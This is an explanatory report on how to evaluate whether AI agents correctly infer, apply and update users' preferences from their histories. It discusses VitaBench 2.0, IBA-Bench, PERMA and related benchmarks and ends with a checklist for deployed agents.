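Users catch only the wrong inferences that lead to a result they notice. To find the others, a developer has to compare the agent's inferences with a right answer. That answer can come from a script, from what the user does next, or from what the user says they wanted.

### Where the right answer comes from

Most benchmarks use scripted profiles. Researchers write down what an invented user prefers, generate a matching history, and check whether the agent acts on the profile. They know the right answer exactly and can change one preference at a time, but the history may not contain enough evidence to infer that answer. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes some preference changes that the history doesn't directly show, such as a user wanting lighter meals for a while because of an illness. An agent that finds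 no sign of the illness can fail the task even if it interpreted the history correctly.

A developer with real logs can instead hide the user's next choice and have the agent predict it, as APeB does with purchases. The choice is real, but it is a noisy measure of taste. Under the noisy-rational rule used for the Porto booking, a user who prefers quiet books the quiet hotel 88% of the time, so an agent that understood this user perfectly would still fail 12% of such tests. An agent can also pass for the wrong reason. If the quiet hotel in Lisbon is also the cheapest, an agent that thinks the user cares only about price will predict the same booking. The developer therefore needs test cases in which a preference for quiet and a preference for low prices would lead to different bookings.

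Users can also say what they prefer. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) pairs logs of real people's daily behaviour with surveys of their implicit preferences and records of when they wanted help. People know reasons for their actions that no log contains. But they may describe the person they would like to be, agree with a statement that fits almost everyone, or not yet know what they like.

These sources can be wrong in different ways, so it helps to use more than one. Suppose the Lisbon user says they prefer quiet hotels but picks central ones on the next three trips. They may have changed their mind, they may have described an ideal rather than what they would actually choose, or the quiet hotels may have cost much more. The developer should find out which explanation is right before marking the agent right or wrong.

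### Testing four abilities separately

VitaBench 2.0 tests four abilities: extracting preferences from a history, applying them, updating them, and noticing when information is missing. One overall score can't show which ability failed, but a developer can find out by repeating the same task and changing one thing at a time.

| Ability | Hold fixed | Change | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting | Request, hotels, tools | Supply the log, or the true preference | Succeeds only with the true preference |
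| Applying | Hotels, tools, true preference | Put the preference in the user's profile, or in the request | Succeeds only when the request states it |
| Updating | Request, hotels, rest of the log | Add one message that changes the preference | Books the same hotel either way |
| Noticing | Log, hotels, tools | Include or leave out a fact the choice depends on | Never asks, or always asks |

Before using a task, the developer should check that it tests memory. *DolphinBench* (2026) requires that an agent complete each task when it has the relevant history and fail when it doesn't. An agent that succeeds without the history may have guessed the answer from the request, and if it fails even with the history, the task may be impossible.

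Suppose an agent must book one of five Lisbon hotels, only one of which fits the user. These invented results show how to find where the agent goes wrong.

| What the agent receives | Correct bookings |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 20% |
| The request and the full log | 50% |
| The request and only the relevant events | 60% |
| The request and the true preference | 75% |
| A request that states the preference | 95% |

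The agent fails 5% of the time even when the request says "book a quiet hotel", probably because it uses the tools badly. The drop from 95% to 75% is a failure of application, because the agent had the preference but didn't act on it. Success falls another 15 points when the agent has to interpret the relevant events itself, and a further 10 when it also has to find them in a long log. Both are failures of extraction, but better search would help with the second and do little for the first.

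The bottom row matters because an agent that can't complete a booking will look as if it ignores preferences. *iPrefBench* (2026) excluded one phone-operating model for this reason. With the user's full history in its input, the model often produced commands that the phone couldn't read and scored only 16.9% for completing actions.

To test whether the agent updates its inference, the developer can add the message about the children who now sleep through anything and repeat the Lisbon request. If the agent still books a quiet hotel, it missed the change or retrieved the old entry. If it books a central hotel at first but goes back to quiet ones after ten unrelated sessions, its memory lost the update. The test should also include a booking that shouldn't change the inference, such as a central hotel for a colleague. An agent that switches to central hotels after that booking updates too readily.

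To test how the agent handles missing information, suppose the log shows that the user wants a quiet hotel on work trips and a central one on holidays. One new request mentions a conference, and another doesn't give the purpose of the trip. The agent should book in the first case and ask in the second. If it books in both, it hasn't noticed that the purpose is missing from the second request. If it asks in both, it is too cautious or hasn't connected the conference with work. If it asks, is told the trip is for work, and still books a central hotel, it has failed to apply the preference.

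### VitaBench 2.0

Chen and colleagues wrote profiles for 56 simulated users, containing more than 2,000 preferences in total, and created 819 tasks in food delivery, local services and travel. Each user has 10 to 20 tasks in date order, with new history added between them. The average user's history has 2,093 events, including 221 purchases, over more than four years. About 20% of the events are deliberately added noise, such as aimless browsing, orders for other people, brief interests and cancellations. Preferences change about 48 times per user, and three quarters of these changes add a preference.

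In one task, a user asks for *tong sui*, a Cantonese sweet soup, at room temperature and delivered to her home. The order must meet seven criteria, two of which appear only in her history: the soup must contain durian, and the shop must be rated at least 4.3. Two shops sell the same durian soup, one rated 5.0 and the other 4.0. An agent that retrieved the past records most similar to the request found her preference for durian but not her minimum rating. It ordered from the shop rated 4.0 and scored zero, even though it met the other six criteria.

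This scoring makes the benchmark strict. An agent that met each of seven independent criteria 90% of the time would pass only 48% of such tasks. The designers also told the model generating the wrong options to make them tempting, with high ratings, famous brands and good prices. In an ordinary shop, more than one option would usually do. The durian criterion also shows the weakness of a scripted answer. The user likes durian, but when the agent offered a choice of shops she said any was fine, and a real person might have been just as happy with mango.

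The agents received the history either in full, as a summary that the model kept rewriting, or as a store of records searched by similarity. The table shows the average score over four runs for some of the models, all of them allowed to reason before answering.

| Model | Full history | Rewritten summary | Similarity search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.503 | 0.454 | 0.430 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro | 0.474 | 0.428 | 0.339 |
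| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.472 | 0.449 | 0.430 |
| GPT-5 | 0.441 | 0.421 | 0.410 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.331 | 0.378 | 0.320 |
| o4-mini | 0.210 | 0.270 | 0.261 |

Of the 27 configurations Chen and colleagues tested, 14 scored higher with the rewritten summary than with the full history. Their conclusion that most models do worse with a memory is true of the strongest models, but not of most configurations. A summary seems to help models that handle long inputs badly and to deprive the others of some detail.

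With the full history, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 66.4% of the tasks in at least one of four runs, but only 33.7% in all four. On about a third of the tasks, the same model with the same log succeeded in some runs and failed in others, an inconsistency that a single run per task could not have shown.

#### With the true preferences supplied

The researchers then gave the models each user's true preferences. The average score rose from 46.0 to 51.2 out of 100 for the Claude models and from 44.1 to 52.7 for the DeepSeek models. These gains closed only about 10% of the gap to a perfect score for Claude and about 15% for DeepSeek. If extracting the preferences were the main difficulty, the scores should have risen much further.

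Most of the difficulty therefore has other causes, and applying the preferences may be only one of them. Some tasks also need a fact that only the user can supply, and others may fail because of the tools or the judge. Running the tasks again with every preference stated in the request, as in the last row of the Lisbon example, would have separated these causes.

Training can help an agent apply users' preferences. In *AutoPersona*, Zhuang, Shen and colleagues (2026) had a small model choose the relevant preferences and pass them to the main agent before each step of a task. In their component tests, reminding the agent at every step instead of once at the start raised the overall score by only 2.2 points. The complete system, which used a small model trained to choose preferences, gained another 10.1 points. Choosing which preferences mattered at each step was apparently harder than remembering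 them.

#### Tasks that require a question

Some tasks depend on a fact that is in neither the log nor the request. In one, a user who can drink strong coffee in the morning but only weak coffee in the afternoon asks for a coffee before a meeting on the 26th. The agent has to ask what time the meeting is. On tasks like this, Claude models averaged 27.4 and DeepSeek models 27.8.

Chen and colleagues conclude that agents often fail to recognize what they don't know. That is plausible, but an agent can also fail these tasks because it missed the rule about afternoons or asked and then ignored the answer. The agents' instructions may also have contributed, since they discouraged excessive questions about anything already in memory. Testing the same request with the meeting time included would have shown how many of the failures came from not asking.

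#### What went wrong

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 read full records of runs by two DeepSeek models to classify the errors. Most errors concerned preferences rather than tool use. Agents often inferred the wrong preference, or ignored the user's preference and picked something popular or highly rated. The newer model made fewer tool errors, so preference errors made up a larger share of its total.

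Supplying the true preferences helped so little that many of these errors were probably failures to use a preference. But the analysis covers only one family of models and relies on another model to interpret the runs. The designers also deliberately made the wrong options look popular, so agents may be misled by popularity less often elsewhere.

#### Results since May 2026

The leaderboard on the *VitaBench 2.0* project page dates from May 2026 and doesn't include frontier models released since then, which may score considerably better.

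Later studies changed the benchmark's setup too much for a direct comparison. Zhuang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on 668 tasks, leaving out those that require asking a question. Their system met 78.4% of the criteria but met every criterion in only 42.5% of the tasks, which again shows how strict the scoring is. Lu and colleagues used a version with 771 tasks and had a different model play the user and judge the results. In that version, their short list of beliefs worked better than the full history.

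### Knowing a preference and acting on it

In *From Profiling to Synthesis*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether an agent acts on what it knows. In their leading example, a user who loves spicy food has just had a wisdom tooth removed and asks the agent to order dinner. The agent orders something spicy, even though it can recall the extraction when asked.

IBA-Bench (for "implicit behavioural alignment") is a benchmark of 6,962 tasks built from 400 invented personas. Each persona combines lasting traits with passing states and roles, which can conflict. Relevant exchanges appear only about once in every 100 turns of the history. The agent either writes something, such as a plan or a message, or fills in the details of an order or booking. The score is the share of hidden requirements the agent meets.

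Every model was better at answering questions about a user's preferences than at acting on them. This is the clearest evidence that quizzing an agent about a user overestimates how well it will serve them. In one task, the user had switched from three meals a day to four, but the agents' diet plans still had three. The agents were better at changing the opening of an article to suit a new preference than at restructuring a whole plan.

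Song and colleagues also built IBA-Agent, which works in four stages:

1. It searches the history with several queries, covering style, structure, trade-offs, past corrections and habits.
2. It removes duplicates, rates each passage from 0 to 10 for how clearly it shows a preference, and keeps those that score at least 5.
3. It extracts the preferences that matter for the task and plans how each should affect the result.
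4. It writes the text or fills in the order according to the plan.

With DeepSeek-V3.2, a plain search of the history scored 66.9, IBA-Agent scored 78.8, and a version that could call its tools more flexibly scored 81.9. In tests on 1,000 tasks, the score fell by 8.3 points without the search stage, by 5.5 when ordinary writing replaced the final stage, and by 2.5 without the planning, so finding the evidence still matters a good deal when it is this sparse. General-purpose agents did no better than a plain search. Claude Code, running on the same DeepSeek model, scored 62.9 overall, though it was much better than the plain search at writing and much worse at medical services.

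#### Recognizing a good answer and producing one

*PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests the same memories in two ways. The agent either picks the best of several written answers, or answers freely and a simulated user decides whether the answer satisfies their preferences. The table compares MemOS, the best memory system on the multiple-choice questions, with a plain search of past conversations. Both used GPT-4o-mini to write the answers.

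| Task | System | Multiple choice | Free answer accepted at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One topic | MemOS | 81.1% | 54.8% |
| One topic | Plain search | 70.2% | 46.1% |
| Several topics | MemOS | 73.2% | 30.6% |
| Several topics | Plain search | 68.2% | 20.4% |

When a task combined several topics, such as a trip that involved both flights and restaurants, MemOS lost only 8 points on multiple choice but 24 on free answers. Multiple choice leaves out much of the difficulty because the agent only has to recognize an answer that fits. An agent that can pick which of two hotel descriptions suits the Lisbon user may still forget to consider noise when it searches for a hotel itself.

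PERMA has only ten users, but it usefully tests the same kind of request before any relevant conversation, right after the last one, and again after sessions on other subjects. Success on the first test shows that the agent can guess the answer without the history. If it fails the second, it didn't extract or apply the preference. If it passes the second but fails the third, it lost the preference in between. On tasks with one topic, all the memory systems became less accurate between the second and third tests.

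Adding noise to a test can sometimes raise a system's score. When the researchers added vague requests, changes of subject and contradictions to the conversations, MemOS's score on the single-topic questions rose from 81.1% to 85.3%. They suggest that the contradictions drew attention to what the user wanted. For example, the correction in "the biggest conference, no, those are too crowded" states the preference more clearly than a smooth conversation might.

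The scores from these benchmarks aren't directly comparable, because IBA-Bench gives partial credit and VitaBench 2.0 doesn't. But both sets of scores suggest that agents often have more information about a user than they use when they act.

### Simulated users and model judges

The simulated user in VitaBench 2.0 doesn't know their own preferences. When asked, they say "whatever" or "you decide", and they accept any result that meets the conditions in the request. This stops the simulator from giving the answer away, but a real user would object to a result they disliked, such as a hotel room above a nightclub, even if it met those conditions. PERMA's simulated user, by contrast, knows every preference and corrects the agent for up to ten turns. A real user would probably give up sooner and do the task themselves.

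An agent that relies on corrections will therefore look better in PERMA than in VitaBench 2.0. Users in both benchmarks are unable to discover during a stay that they dislike the hotel. Generated histories are also tidier than those of real people. The prompt used to generate VitaBench 2.0's histories required every change of preference to be observable and all personal content to be traceable to the profile.

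Language models also grade most of the results. In VitaBench 2.0, GPT-4.1 both plays the user and judges the agent, so a misunderstanding of the task could affect both roles. Strict scoring magnifies a judge's mistakes. If a judge misjudged 5% of criteria, a perfect agent would pass a task with seven criteria only about 70% of the time. A program can check some criteria without a judge, by comparing a shop's rating with 4.3 or an address with the one on file.

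Two of the three judges in IBA-Bench, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a small Qwen model, were also among the models tested. Averaging the three reduces the influence of any one, but they may all favor the same kinds of answer. Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. When Song and colleagues had 200 tasks checked for quality, two people agreed 80.2% of the time, while AI annotators agreed 94.0% of the time. The people may have been careless, or they may have noticed problems that the models all missed.

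### Exploration goes unlabelled

None of these benchmarks measures whether an agent can tell exploration from deliberate choice. VitaBench 2.0 includes exploratory browsing in its planted noise but doesn't score it separately. The paper also calls most of the 2,093 events exploratory because they didn't end in a purchase, a label that would also cover the careful comparison before a deliberate choice. PERMA makes the opposite assumption, that a user's first contact with a subject establishes their initial preferences.

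A direct test could use two versions of the Porto session with the same clicks. In one, the user has settled on the quiet hotel, while in the other they are holding a room as they keep looking. If the two are equally likely and the agent has nothing to tell them apart, its probability that the user prefers quiet should be 0.69 in both. The tester then adds a clue, such as the message "just holding this one for now" or "that's the one, all sorted". The probability should fall towards 0.50 after the first message and rise towards 0.88 after the second. If it stays at 0.88 throughout, the agent is treating every booking as a decision.

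Developers could ask a small sample of users right after a real session whether they were choosing or just looking. The sample should be small because the question may prompt people to decide. Developers could then roughly check the answers against later cancellations.

### Checklist for a deployed agent

1. **Trace what is stored.** Draw a random sample of inferred preferences and follow each back to its events. Check who made the choice, for whom, and what else was on offer. Count the entries that rest on a single event or on the agent's own actions.
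2. **Get the right answer from two sources.** Show some users the inference with its evidence, and compare their replies with what they choose next from a varied list.
3. **Discard tasks that don't test memory.** Remove any that the agent passes without the history, and check that a person can solve the rest with it.
4. **Locate the losses.** Run the same tasks with the full log, the relevant events, the true preference, and a request that states it. Judge the finished booking or document, not the agent's description of the user.
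5. **Change one event at a time.** Try a real change of taste, a gift, a one-off need and a trial. Only the real change should alter the lasting preference. Test again after unrelated sessions.
6. **Pair the requests.** Give the agent one request with a necessary fact and one without it. Count unnecessary questions as well as missing ones.
7. **Test restraint.** Include questions that need no personal information, as OP-Bench does, and interests that have ended, as in PersonaMem-v3.
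8. **Repeat every run.** Report how often the agent succeeds every time as well as on average. With 100 tasks, a score near 50% is uncertain by about ten points either way.
9. **Check the judge.** Let a program mark whatever it can, and have people review a sample of the passes and failures.
10. **Separate mistakes by cost.** A wrong refundable room and a wrong non-refundable week shouldn't count the same.
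11. **Test again after every change of model or memory.** In *DolphinBench*, the ranking of memory systems depended on the agent that used them, and the most expensive agent was neither the most accurate nor the fastest.
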